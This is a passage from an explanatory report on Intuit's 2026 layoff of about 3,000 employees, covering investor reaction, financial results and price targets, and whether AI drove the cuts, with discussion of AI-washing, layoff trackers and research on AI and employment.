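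Balazs said that within about two months, most people had accepted the change and the rest had left. He called the number who left "remarkably small" but gave no figure, and said he had expected to lose more of the most skilled coders and marketers. These departures were voluntary and separate from Intuit's roughly 3,000 layoffs.

Balazs led the change he describes, and some engineers saw it differently. The anonymous Glassdoor reviewers were still complaining about the pressure to use AI around the time of the layoff, at least two months after the switch. Employees who dislike a new way of working may stay because they need the salary or cannot find another job, and Balazs would count them as having accepted it.

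Kasten later left too, and Balazs said the departure was voluntary. Balazs took over Kasten's teams and promoted Kumar Sricharan to chief architect. Sricharan has worked on Intuit's AI since 2017, and his background is more in AI than in software.

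## How investors reacted and what the later results showed

Intuit's shares had already lost about 42% of their value in 2026 when the company published its May results, largely because investors feared that AI would let people do their taxes and books without Intuit. On 21 May, the day after the layoff, the shares fell another 20%. TurboTax probably contributed more to that fall than the job cuts did. Intuit's profits then rose sharply, but its shares were even cheaper by November.

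### The fear that AI would replace Intuit

Investors were selling software shares over AI well before the layoff. On 10 April 2026, Intuit's shares fell 4.3% to their lowest point since February, in a sell-off that also hit Adobe and Salesforce, according to StockStory (2026). Investors worried that customers would use AI tools instead of paying for established software.

Rooprai and Babu (2026), in *Intuit misses quarterly revenue estimates, announces plans to cut 17% of workforce*, explained the fear that AI would hurt TurboTax. Intuit has long charged extra for tax guidance, and a general-purpose AI model can now give similar guidance without Intuit's data. They slightly overstated the threat, because a chatbot that explains a deduction does not prepare and file the return. But a customer who used to buy a more expensive version of TurboTax to get a question answered may no longer need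 to.

### "Confidence, not code"

Goodarzi answered this fear by saying that customers "buy confidence, not code" and spend at least seven times as much on experts as on software. Aujla repeated the line when Investing.com asked whether the market was pricing the AI risk fairly, according to *Intuit slumps to more than five-year low on slashed TurboTax outlook* (2026). He called AI "a clear net tailwind" and said general AI agents could not match models built on decades of real customers' data.

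In tax, the figure comes from comparing the $37 billion Americans spend on assisted tax with the $5 billion they spend on DIY. Experts charge more than software does, so the gap in customers is smaller than the gap in spending. If an expert costs $250 and a DIY product costs $50, spending 7.4 times as much on experts means only about 1.5 times as many customers.

Goodarzi also told analysts in May that spending on experts had risen over the previous five years even as software improved, according to Insider Monkey's transcript. That trend may not continue, because most software in those years could not discuss a customer's own finances in plain language. But the 2026 tax season offers some support for his view. TurboTax Live gained 38% more customers and its retention rate rose two percentage points, even though taxpayers could already ask a chatbot for help.

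The argument barely applies to the rest of TurboTax, which still brought in 47% of its revenue, because those customers had chosen software over an expert. Goodarzi said the ones who left did so because of price and denied that AI was involved, but the two explanations can overlap. Someone who can get tax questions answered free elsewhere has less reason to pay TurboTax's price for help and may switch to a cheaper program.

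AI could also make human experts cheaper. Intuit plans to use it to let each of its experts serve more customers, and rival tax firms can do the same. Customers might then still pay for the confidence they get from an expert's help, but pay less.

### The results of 20 May

Intuit's revenue for the quarter ending on 30 April was $8.56 billion, up 10% from a year earlier. The company earned $11.09 a share under standard accounting rules and $12.80 a share on an adjusted (non-GAAP) basis, which excludes costs such as the shares Intuit gives its staff.

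News outlets disagreed about how Intuit's revenue compared with analysts' estimates. Rooprai and Babu, writing for Reuters, called it a miss against an average estimate of $8.61 billion from the data firm LSEG. Investing.com used an average of $8.54 billion and called the result in line. Bloomberg's Ford and Wollman (2026) wrote in *Intuit Sees Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Layoffs* that revenue was ahead of estimates. Data firms can get different averages because they survey different analysts. The two published averages were less than 1% apart, and revenue was close to both. The outlets agreed that adjusted earnings beat estimates of about $12.55 per share.

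Most of the forecasts were also better than expected. Intuit raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2026 from $21.0–21.2 billion to about $21.35 billion, and its adjusted earnings forecast from about $23.08 a share to $23.83. For the quarter ending in July, Intuit expected revenue to grow by 11–12%, while analysts had expected 8%. The main disappointment was TurboTax, whose forecast fell by $38 million.

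### Three falls in two days

The shares fell in three steps as investors learned more.

| Time | Fall | What investors had just learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, morning | Nearly 5% | Reuters' report of the layoff |
| 20 May, after regular trading | 10% | The results, the forecasts and Intuit's own announcement |
| 21 May, at the close | 20%, to $307.07 | The executives' answers and analysts' notes |

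The last two falls overlap because both start from the closing price on 20 May. The morning's fall came before that close. If all of it had lasted until the end of the day, the total loss over the two days would have been about 24%.

Ford and Wollman reported that 21 May was the shares' worst day since March 2003. Their headline mentions only the layoff, but investors had known about it since 20 May, when Reuters reported the size of the cut and the reasons for it while the market was open. The shares lost less than 5% that morning, and some of that may have been nervousness before the results. The much larger fall came after investors saw the TurboTax figures.

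The layoff could still have added to the second day's fall. After seeing the TurboTax results, some investors may have come to see the job cuts as a sign that Intuit's leaders expected slower growth. In that case the layoff and the tax results together did more damage than either would have alone. It is impossible to separate the two effects using share prices, because Intuit published its results and officially announced the layoff at the same time. But a layoff that adds to profit would not normally reduce a company's value by a fifth.

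### A $38 million cut and a $21 billion loss

A 20% fall to $307.07 means that the shares had closed at about $384 the day before. Each share therefore lost about $77, and Intuit had roughly 276 million of them:

$77 × 276 million ≈ $21 billion

Intuit's loss in market value was about 550 times the $38 million cut in its TurboTax forecast. Even if that cut came entirely out of profit and recurred every year indefinitely, an investor who wanted a 10% return would value the loss at only $380 million.

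Investors must therefore have changed their view of much more than one tax season, and a small change in expected growth can have a large effect. Suppose they want a 10% annual return and expect Intuit's profit to grow by 6% a year indefinitely. A simple valuation divides the coming year's profit by the difference between the two rates:

1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06) = 25 times profit

If investors lower their growth forecast to 5%, the valuation falls from 25 to 20 times profit, a drop of 20%. A disappointing season at Intuit's best-known brand could easily take a percentage point off their forecast, especially if they already feared AI.

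### What analysts thought

Kirk Materne of Evercore ISI said the weakness in TurboTax reopened the debate over whether AI was hurting Intuit. Rautmare (2026), in *INTU Hit By Wave Of Price Target Cuts After ‘Expectation Mismatch’*, reported that Wells Fargo expected the loss of low-earning customers to keep the shares in a "can't disprove AI disruption penalty box for now". Intuit can report that customers left over price, but it can't easily prove that AI had no part in their decision.

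Other analysts thought the shares had fallen too far. Morgan Stanley's Keith Weiss admitted that TurboTax Live had not lifted the shares as he had expected. The service's revenue growth had slowed to 36% from 47% a year earlier, and heavy promotion had reduced the average revenue per return by 1%. But he considered the shares very cheap for a company whose earnings he expected to grow by at least 15% a year.

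Barclays' Raimo Lenschow partly blamed Intuit's leaders for the size of the reaction. They had sounded very optimistic before the results, which created what Barclays called an "expectations mismatch". The investor who brought the proposed class action makes a stronger version of the same complaint.

KeyBanc's Alex Markgraff was one of the few analysts to comment on the layoff itself, and he liked the plan for a flatter, faster organisation. He still cut his price target, the level he expected the shares to reach, because of the problems in DIY tax and the uncertainty over Intuit's prices. The table shows four of the targets Rautmare reported.

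| Firm | Old target | New target | New target compared with $307.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyBanc | $520 | $450 | 47% higher |
| Barclays | $540 | $443 | 44% higher |
| BMO Capital | $550 | $412 | 34% higher |
| Wells Fargo | $425 | $360 | 17% higher |

All four firms still expected the shares to recover, and all except Wells Fargo kept a positive rating. Their old targets had been unreliable, though, as each was above the shares' closing price on 20 May, before the 20% fall.

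### Where the savings were to go

Goodarzi told Zelnick, the Deutsche Bank analyst, that "a big chunk" of the money saved on staff would go to profit margins and earnings per share. He said a smaller part would go to assisted tax, money services and the mid-market, and that these areas already had enough funding because Intuit had become more productive.

Aujla confirmed that most of the savings would become profit, unlike in 2024, and promised that earnings per share would grow by at least a mid-teens percentage each year.

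Neither executive said how much the layoff would save. If each of the 3,094 employees cost Intuit $250,000 a year, the savings would be about $770 million a year. If three-quarters of that went to profit, operating income would rise by about $580 million. Operating income was $5.9 billion in fiscal 2026, so 15% growth the next year would require about $880 million more. By this rough estimate, the layoff could supply about two-thirds of one year's promised growth.

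It can do so only once, however. The savings continue in later years and keep profit higher, but they don't make it grow faster. In the simple valuation above, a 10% increase in profit raises the value of the shares by 10%, while a one-point cut in expected growth lowers it by 20%. Intuit could therefore save a great deal on staff and still disappoint its investors.

### Share buybacks

Intuit was also raising its earnings per share by buying back shares. It spent $5.5 billion on buybacks in fiscal 2026, 96% more than the year before, according to its August results. It spent $2.1 billion of that between May and July, the quarter in which it announced the layoff. The year's buybacks exceeded the company's net income of $4.6 billion and were almost 19 times the cost of the layoff.

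Intuit's net income rose 18% in fiscal 2026, but its earnings per share rose 20% because the average number of shares fell by 2% as the company bought back stock. The number would have fallen further if Intuit had not also issued new shares to its staff, whose share-based pay cost $2.1 billion that year.

Aujla told analysts on 20 May that the shares were "compelling value". By 20 November they had fallen about 23% from their 20 May close. The lower price lets Intuit buy back more shares for the same money. If it spent all of the roughly $3.3 billion in cash from the Mailchimp sale at $294 a share, it could buy back about 4% of the company.

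Intuit was already spending heavily on its own shares before the layoff, so the buybacks do not prove that it cut jobs to pay for them, but they do show that it had other ways to fund its growth areas. Spending billions of dollars on buybacks weakens the argument that a company needs to save on staff in order to invest, though Goodarzi and Aujla had mostly argued that a smaller company would be faster and more profitable.

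### The August results

The shares recovered some of their losses over the summer and closed at $357.46 on 25 August, 16% above their May low. Intuit published its annual results that afternoon. *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue* (Estrada, 2026) reports that adjusted earnings for the quarter were $4.03 a share, above the $3.58 that analysts expected, but that the shares fell by about 9% in after-hours trading.

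Investors were reacting to the forecast. Intuit expected revenue of $23.28–23.51 billion in fiscal 2027, below the $23.72 billion analysts had expected. That would be growth of 9–10%, down from 14% the year before. "I'm resetting expectations," Goodarzi said, and he held himself accountable for poor performance in DIY tax and among the smallest business customers.

Slow customer growth was the main problem. Intuit ended the year with 8.9 million paying online business customers, only 3% more than a year earlier, while revenue per customer rose 15%, according to Intuit's August remarks. Revenue from the business products had been growing mainly because existing customers paid more, through higher prices and extra services, and a company can't rely on that for as long as it can on adding new customers.

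Intuit also lowered its growth expectations. It expected its business products to grow by 10–15% a year over three years, compared with the 15–20% range analysts had asked about in May, and its consumer business to grow by 4–8% a year. These forecasts supported the view of investors who had concluded from the small TurboTax miss in May that Intuit would grow more slowly, whatever part AI played in the slowdown.

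The next day JPMorgan and Bank of America withdrew their recommendations to buy the shares, according to SentiSense's *Analysts Slash Intuit Price Targets on Aug 26* (2026). JPMorgan cut its target from $605 to $331. Piper Sandler raised its target from $250 to $290 but kept its negative rating.

Intuit changed its definition of adjusted profit in the same results. From August 2026 it counted share-based pay as an expense, which makes the new figures lower and more realistic. On the new definition, Intuit forecast that adjusted operating income would grow 17–18%, from about $6.9 billion in fiscal 2026 to about $8.1 billion in fiscal 2027. The figure of $8.9 billion for fiscal 2026 uses the old definition, so it is not comparable with the forecast.

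### The final charge and the headcount

Intuit had recorded a $293 million restructuring charge by 31 July, slightly below its original estimate. The charge reduced GAAP earnings for the quarter by $1.08 a share, to $1.34, almost the same as a year earlier.

Intuit probably had little left to pay after that. In the following quarter, its adjusted operating income was $178 million higher than its GAAP operating income. If amortization of acquired businesses and technology continued at the previous quarter's rate, it accounted for about $164 million of the difference, leaving about $14 million for everything else, including any further restructuring costs. The final charge was therefore probably close to $300 million.

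The headcount is harder to establish. An undated company profile on Google and Morningstar both list 18,600 employees, far more than the roughly 15,100 who should have remained after the layoff. That number may predate the layoff, or it may come from Intuit's annual count on 31 July, which may have included the departing American staff because it was their last working day. A July 2027 count would exclude them, but by then Intuit will also have hired new people and probably transferred Mailchimp's staff to Bending Spoons.

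### The first quarter after the layoff

August to October 2026 was the first quarter in which most of the departing employees were off the payroll. SmartArena's *Intuit zvýšil štvrťročné tržby o 12 % a dohodol predaj Mailchimpu* (2026) reports that revenue rose 12% to $4.35 billion and GAAP operating income rose 63% to $868 million. Intuit's costs, calculated as the difference between the two, rose only 4%, from $3.35 billion to $3.49 billion.

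If the layoff saves about $770 million a year, as estimated, it explains much of the difference. It would have saved about $190 million in the quarter. Without that saving, costs would have risen by about 10% and profit would have grown much more slowly. Other efficiencies may also have helped, and Intuit did not report the layoff's savings separately.

Intuit's forecasts suggest the same thing. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. The table uses the midpoint of each forecast range.

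| Fiscal year | Revenue | GAAP operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $18.83 billion | $4.92 billion | 26.1% |
| 2026 | $21.45 billion | $5.88 billion | 27.4% |
| 2027, August forecast | $23.40 billion | $7.45 billion | 31.8% |
| 2027, November forecast | $23.22 billion | $7.45 billion | 32.1% |

Without the restructuring charge, the margin in fiscal 2026 would have been 28.8%. The margin forecast in August is therefore about three percentage points higher, close to what a $770 million saving would produce by itself. Aujla had said that Intuit would spend part of the savings on marketing and new products, so either other efficiencies are offsetting that spending or the layoff is saving more than the estimated $770 million.

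### The forecast cut of 19 November

Intuit confirmed its forecasts on 17 September, according to dpa-AFX's *Intuit Reiterates Q1, FY27 Outlook* (2026). Two months later, it lowered the midpoint of its revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 by $173 million, or 0.7%.

The whole cut to Intuit's revenue forecast came from Credit Karma, which it now expected to bring in $2.72–2.83 billion, down from $2.92–2.97 billion. At the middle of the new range, Credit Karma would grow by about 5%, after growing 20% in fiscal 2026. SmartArena reported that Credit Karma's revenue from personal loans and insurance was still growing but that its credit card revenue had fallen. In May, Credit Karma's growth had more than made up for the shortfall at TurboTax, but six months later Credit Karma was the weak part of the consumer business.

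Intuit kept its profit forecast unchanged, so it must have expected to spend about $173 million less than it had planned in August. The company was protecting its earnings as Aujla had promised, but investors again paid more attention to growth. 24/7 Wall St. reported that adjusted earnings of $2.91 a share beat the estimate of $2.64, but that the forecast cuts still put pressure on the shares.

Intuit's shares had already fallen 7.1% on 17 November, to $321.10, on a day when Salesforce and ServiceNow lost about as much or more. On the morning of 20 November, Intuit's shares fell another 5%, to $294, according to BFM Bourse's *Intuit chute sur des perspectives et une cession décevantes*. That price was 4% below the close on 21 May and about 56% below the price at the start of the year.

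Intuit was making more money than before the layoff, but investors were paying less for each dollar of its forecast earnings. At $294, the shares cost about 14.5 times the GAAP earnings Intuit forecast for fiscal 2027. On 21 May, they had cost about 19 times its GAAP forecast for fiscal 2026.

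## Whether AI caused the cuts

Many news outlets presented the layoff as an AI story, but Goodarzi told analysts, "This was not about AI." They could disagree partly because a layoff can be "about AI" in several ways. AI might have taken over the departing employees' work or made some of their jobs less necessary. Intuit might have wanted to spend the money from their salaries on AI, or fear of AI might have pushed it to raise its profits. AI might also have changed what the company wanted its managers to do. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

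### The headlines

The first report of the layoff barely linked it to AI. Reuters' *Exclusive-Intuit to cut 17% of global jobs to streamline operations, memo shows* (2026) mentioned AI only as one of the "key bets" Intuit wanted to focus on. Other outlets used the same information under headlines that linked the layoff to AI more strongly. Iyer, who relied on Reuters, wrote in TechCrunch that Intuit was cutting staff "to refocus on AI". The change is clearest in Allwork.Space's *Intuit To Cut 17% Of Workforce In Latest AI-Linked Tech Restructuring* (2026), which repeats Reuters' account almost word for word under that headline.

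The memo partly supports these headlines. Under the last of his five changes, Goodarzi wrote that Intuit was cutting back in some areas "to better align resources with our 3 Big Bets", which include the AI platform. But he did not give AI as a reason for eliminating any job, and the phrase "to refocus on AI" presents one of three priorities as the purpose of the whole layoff.

HRD America more fairly criticized Goodarzi's memo for not discussing how the staff cuts were related to AI, which Intuit was expanding at the same time. Employees and reporters had to work that out for themselves.

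### Three denials of different strength

Goodarzi's denial on the call was a reply to Zelnick, the Deutsche Bank analyst, who had asked about AI efficiencies and "a structural shift from labor to tokens", according to Insider Monkey's transcript. AI suppliers charge for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text, so Zelnick was asking whether Intuit was starting to spend on AI what it had previously spent on people.

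Goodarzi said that the layoff was not about AI, and added that the AI tools Intuit used internally were driving "a lot of our efficiencies and margin expansion". By his account, those efficiencies had not led to the job cuts.

An Intuit spokesperson gave Christopher a narrower denial, writing that the decisions "were not driven by AI replacing employees". That statement could be true even if AI influenced the layoff in some other way.

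Goodarzi's broadest denial is "None of it had to do with AI", but news outlets disagree about where he said it. SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026) places it on the analysts' call. eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech’s AI Restructuring Wave* (2026) places it on CNBC's *Mad Money*. So does Traders Union's *Intuit says workforce cut aimed to streamline operations, not AI-driven replacement*, which cites CNBC's report of the interview with host Jim Cramer.

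CNBC is almost certainly right, because the sentence does not appear in the transcript of the call. Goodarzi did tell analysts that "none of this has anything to do with AI", but he was answering a question about tax from Morgan Stanley's Keith Weiss, and his next sentence was about getting the price right for low earners. Quoting that line as a denial about the layoff takes it out of context.

Christopher and CFO Dive (2026) also report that Aujla denied on the call that the layoffs were linked to AI. In the transcript, Aujla endorses Goodarzi's answer but does not mention AI in his own reply to Zelnick.

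### Whether AI does the departing employees' work

The simplest claim, that Intuit replaced people with software, has the least support. No Intuit executive has named a system that took over the work of a project office or a business operations team. The AI agents Intuit advertises mostly do bookkeeping and tax work for its customers, which was not the job of the coordinators it laid off.

Several of the reasons for the layoff, including duplicated work between marketing teams and Mailchimp's stalled growth, do not depend on AI. The timing also makes it unlikely that AI replaced staff on a large scale. Intuit's engineers had switched to coding agents less than three months before the announcement, and the review behind the layoff had already lasted "several months", so Intuit had little time to find out which jobs the agents could do before it chose which ones to cut.

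AI often takes over only part of a job, which makes replacement hard to see from outside. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, described a large company whose AI system answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits. The human resources staff kept their jobs and spent more time on career advice, but another company could use the same system to employ fewer human resources staff. Intuit may have saved some coordinators' time by having AI write progress reports, for example, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

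### Faster building and fewer supporting roles

The best evidence that AI contributed to the layoff came from Goodarzi, within a minute or two of his denial. He included product managers and designers among the coordinating roles Intuit had cut, and said the company had more of them than it might need "because of what is possible in terms of how fast you can build".

He did not mention AI in that sentence, and Intuit's single platform could also help its teams build faster. But in a regulatory filing for the same quarter, quoted by CFO Dive, Intuit wrote that its generative AI system had "enabled us to fuel innovation with unparalleled speed". If AI makes building faster, and Intuit needs fewer designers and product managers as a result, then AI helped cause some of the cuts.

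The second step is less obvious than Goodarzi made it sound, because his argument works only if faster building also reduces the planning. Suppose a product manager takes a month to plan a feature and engineers take a month to build it. If AI lets the engineers finish in two weeks, they will spend the other two waiting for the next plan, and Intuit will need more product managers. But an engineer who can make a trial version in a day might build three, show them to customers and keep the best one, without waiting for a designer's drawings or a product manager's written plan.

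Intuit might also have built the same number of features with fewer engineers, who would then need fewer people to support them. Goodarzi did not say which he meant. He also gave no number for the product managers and designers, so this claim could account for anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred of the roughly 3,000 cuts.

### Whether the savings pay for AI

A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI that does not do those jobs. Andy Challenger said in April that even where AI is not replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Ford and Wollman came close to giving this explanation for Intuit's layoffs when they wrote that the cuts would reduce costs while the company invested in AI products.

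The known figures do not suggest that Intuit needed the savings to pay for AI. Goodarzi and Aujla planned to keep most of the savings as profit. If Intuit's contract with OpenAI runs for three years, it would cost about $33 million a year, roughly 4% of the estimated $770 million that the layoff saves annually. The company does not publish what it pays Anthropic or how much AI its own staff use. If its 9,000 technology employees each used $10,000 worth of AI a year, the bill would be $90 million, about 12% of the savings.

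Part of the savings may well go to AI products, because Intuit uses AI in all the areas where it is investing. But the company was already paying for that work, and it spent far more buying back its shares in fiscal 2026 than the layoff is likely to save in a year.

Meta and Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, fit this explanation better. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, on the same day as Intuit, and Christopher reported that it was reducing costs to invest more in AI agents and infrastructure. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned staff that "success isn't a given", which CFO Dive took to refer to the AI industry. CFO Dive also reported that Cisco had announced earlier in May that it would cut 4,000 jobs as it sharpened its focus on AI. Both companies connected their cuts to investing in AI, without necessarily claiming that AI could do the jobs. Intuit's memo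 included a similar priority, but its leaders denied that the cuts were connected to it and told investors that the savings would mainly raise profit.

### Pressure from investors

AI may have affected the layoff through Intuit's share price, even if it changed nothing inside the company. The shares had fallen more than 40% in 2026 before the May results, largely because investors feared AI. A company in that position has good reason to show that its profits will keep growing, and cutting payroll is a quick way to raise them.

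Goodarzi used the layoff to reassure investors on the call. Siti Panigrahi, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, said investors were worried about AI disrupting growth, and asked how Intuit could give shareholders confidence in its growth and profit margins. Goodarzi said, in part, that Intuit was focused on running the company efficiently, which was partly "why we reduced our workforce by 17%". He then promised that earnings per share would grow by more than 15%.

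He had made a similar connection at the end of his prepared remarks, when he praised Intuit's habit of approaching its business as if it were the first day and called this the most important thing to do "in the era of AI". His three steps were to expand the company's fast-growing businesses, change the business model in its core market, and reduce its costs.

Goodarzi was presenting the layoff to investors after he had decided on it, so these answers don't show that he would have kept more staff if the shares had held their value. Intuit also cut 10% of its workforce in 2024, when investors were much less worried that AI would replace its products. Still, the timing fits, because much of the fall in the share price came in the months when Intuit was reviewing its structure. Of the five claims, this one could best explain the size of the layoff, since a company under pressure to raise profits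 has reason to cut more deeply than a reorganisation requires.

### Managing agents instead of people

Aujla gave an AI-related reason for the change in management. He told The Wall Street Journal that he wanted more employees to work directly with customers, and described their role in this age as "managing agents as opposed to, you know, managing a set of people". eWeek reports that Aujla, too, denied a direct link between the cuts and Intuit's own use of automated systems.

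Goodarzi gave the removal of management layers as the first cause of the layoff. If a person who used to supervise six employees now supervises several AI agents, Intuit needs fewer managers of people. That would also fit what Balazs, the chief technology officer, said about engineers directing coding agents.

But Aujla's remark is better evidence of how Intuit wants to operate than of why it cut particular jobs. He was describing how he wanted people to work from then on, and he did not say that Intuit had chosen which managers to lay off because agents had replaced their teams. Intuit has not reported how many of its employees manage agents, and there is little evidence of how far the change had gone outside engineering by May.

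### How Intuit could defend its denial

Intuit could reply that AI is now part of everything it does, so its executives can hardly discuss any decision without mentioning it. It has called itself an AI-driven company since 2019. The question is whether Intuit would have made the cuts without AI, and most of its stated reasons would still apply. It would have had too many layers of management, two overlapping consumer businesses and a marketing product that had stopped growing.

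Aujla's interview with Estrada supports this reply. Estrada presented the layoff as part of a 40-year habit of asking whether the company has the right structure for the next decade. He also told her that "velocity is so critical", and companies wanted to move fast long before they had AI agents.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that AI replaced 3,000 people. It does not justify the statement that "none of it" had to do with AI, because Goodarzi had told analysts that building faster reduced the need for some roles. Intuit's wish for more speed is also hard to separate from AI, since AI tools are one reason its competitors can move faster. The spokesperson's denial that AI replaced employees is consistent with all the public evidence, but Goodarzi's denial on television is not.

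### AI washing and its opposite

"AI washing" means falsely attributing a layoff to AI. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" (Fortune, 2026), but added that AI was also displacing some workers. Altman sells AI to employers, so he has an interest in playing down the jobs it eliminates, but people who don't sell AI have made the same point. The research firm Oxford Economics suspected some companies of trying "to dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Fortune, 2026), perhaps to hide bad news such as having hired too many people.

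One expert told Quartz that companies benefit from blaming layoffs on AI because the explanation is hard to disprove, investors reward it, and it shifts responsibility away from the people in charge. The expert also cited research by the consultancy Forrester, which found that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI system ready to take over the work. They were cutting jobs because of what they expected AI to do later.

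Economists have also noted that companies cited AI for more than 54,000 American job cuts in 2025 but tariffs for fewer than 8,000, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. They thought that tariffs, past over-hiring and the wish for higher profits were more likely causes of many of the layoffs attributed to AI.

Intuit, by contrast, did not blame AI for the layoffs, and some observers approved. Constellation Research gave Goodarzi credit because he "didn't hide behind AI", and The Stack wrote that Intuit was going against a trend. But Intuit also had reasons to play down AI's role, so turning down a popular excuse doesn't by itself make Goodarzi's account credible.

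Intuit's leaders were asking engineers and marketers to adopt AI agents, and some of those employees were already afraid of losing their jobs or their professional identity. They would have been less willing to help if they thought 3,000 colleagues had just lost their jobs because of the agents. Intuit also sells reassurance from human experts and tells customers they need a person to check the software. It would weaken that argument if it announced that software could replace its own employees.

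Investors' fear of competition gave Intuit another reason to deny that AI caused the cuts. If AI could do the work of Intuit's designers and product managers, a competitor could use the same AI to build a cheaper version of QuickBooks. In 2024, before this fear was widespread, Goodarzi willingly presented a layoff as part of Intuit's move into AI. This doesn't show that the 2026 denial was dishonest, but it does mean that Intuit had less to lose by making it than it might seem.

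### How trackers count AI layoffs

The best-known count of AI-related layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which publishes monthly totals of job cuts announced by US-based employers. It sorts the cuts by the reasons employers give but does not check whether those reasons are true. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns readers to treat the totals with caution.

Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 of the 97,006 cuts they announced in May, or 40%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). They attributed another 9,942 to "restructuring". Because Intuit denied that AI was the reason for its layoff, its cuts should have been counted under restructuring, but the published totals are not broken down by company. Intuit's roughly 3,000 cuts would make up 8% of the month's AI total if Challenger counted them all there because of the headlines,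 or nearly a third of the restructuring total if it counted them there.

Goldman Sachs uses a similar rule. Lichtenberg reported that its economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 in which the company named AI as the reason. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025, last updated October 2026) also includes companies outside the United States. The table compares the three counts. Its Challenger figure comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

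| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Cuts announced by US-based employers that cite AI | January–November 2026 | 142,393 |
| Goldman Sachs | Corporate layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason | May 2023–October 2026 | 208,000 |
| Duarte | Layoffs in which AI or automation was "directly named as a driver" | January–early October 2026 | 172,871 |

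Trackers do not always apply their rules strictly. Duarte includes 1,700 job cuts at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, but gives no evidence that AI caused them. Duarte notes that ASML had record orders because of the AI boom, and quotes its finance chief saying that the company was acting from "a moment of strength". Goodarzi said much the same about Intuit. Intuit's layoff should not be on the list under the stated rule, but it could be if judged by the same standard as ASML's.

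The monthly figures are another reason for doubt. AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7% in January to 40% in May. In October it was about 3%, based on Lichtenberg's count of 1,265 AI-related cuts and the total of 43,994 given by Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. In November it rose to 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI's ability to replace workers cannot have fallen and recovered that sharply in six months. A few large announcements can change the monthly share a lot, and employers may also change the reasons they prefer to give.

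Over the first 11 months of 2026, employers cited AI for about 21% of announced cuts. The true share could be higher or lower, because some companies blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, known as AI washing, and others play down its role. The count also leaves out jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as when a company doesn't replace an employee who leaves.

### What research has found

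Economists have tried to measure AI's effect on jobs without relying on employers' explanations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that the effect on total American employment was probably still small in 2026.

Researchers can look for job losses from AI by ranking occupations by how much of their work AI could affect and comparing unemployment across them. After 2022, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were causing mass layoffs, unemployment should have risen clearly more among the most exposed workers.

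In a US Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected the size of their workforce, and those firms were as likely to report an increase as a decrease. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their spending on AI had not yet changed their headcount or raised productivity. The review also cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years. Companies that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, so the study does not prove that AI creates jobs.

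The evidence of harm is stronger for young workers. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell among people starting their careers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Other factors, such as higher interest rates, may have caused part of the early decline among young workers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, the decline was not notable until 2024.

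Goldman's economists found a larger effect than some of these surveys suggest. Using a model that estimates AI's net effect instead of counting announcements, they put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. They found these losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, which overlap with the kinds of work Intuit cut.

None of these studies can establish why one company laid off 3,000 people, but they make it less likely that AI had replaced most of those workers, because few firms had reported replacing workers on that scale. The Stanford review also reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly when companies combine roles or decide not to fill jobs. At Intuit, such an effect would appear after the layoff, if the company kept growing without hiring replacements for the coordinators, designers and product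 managers it had let go.
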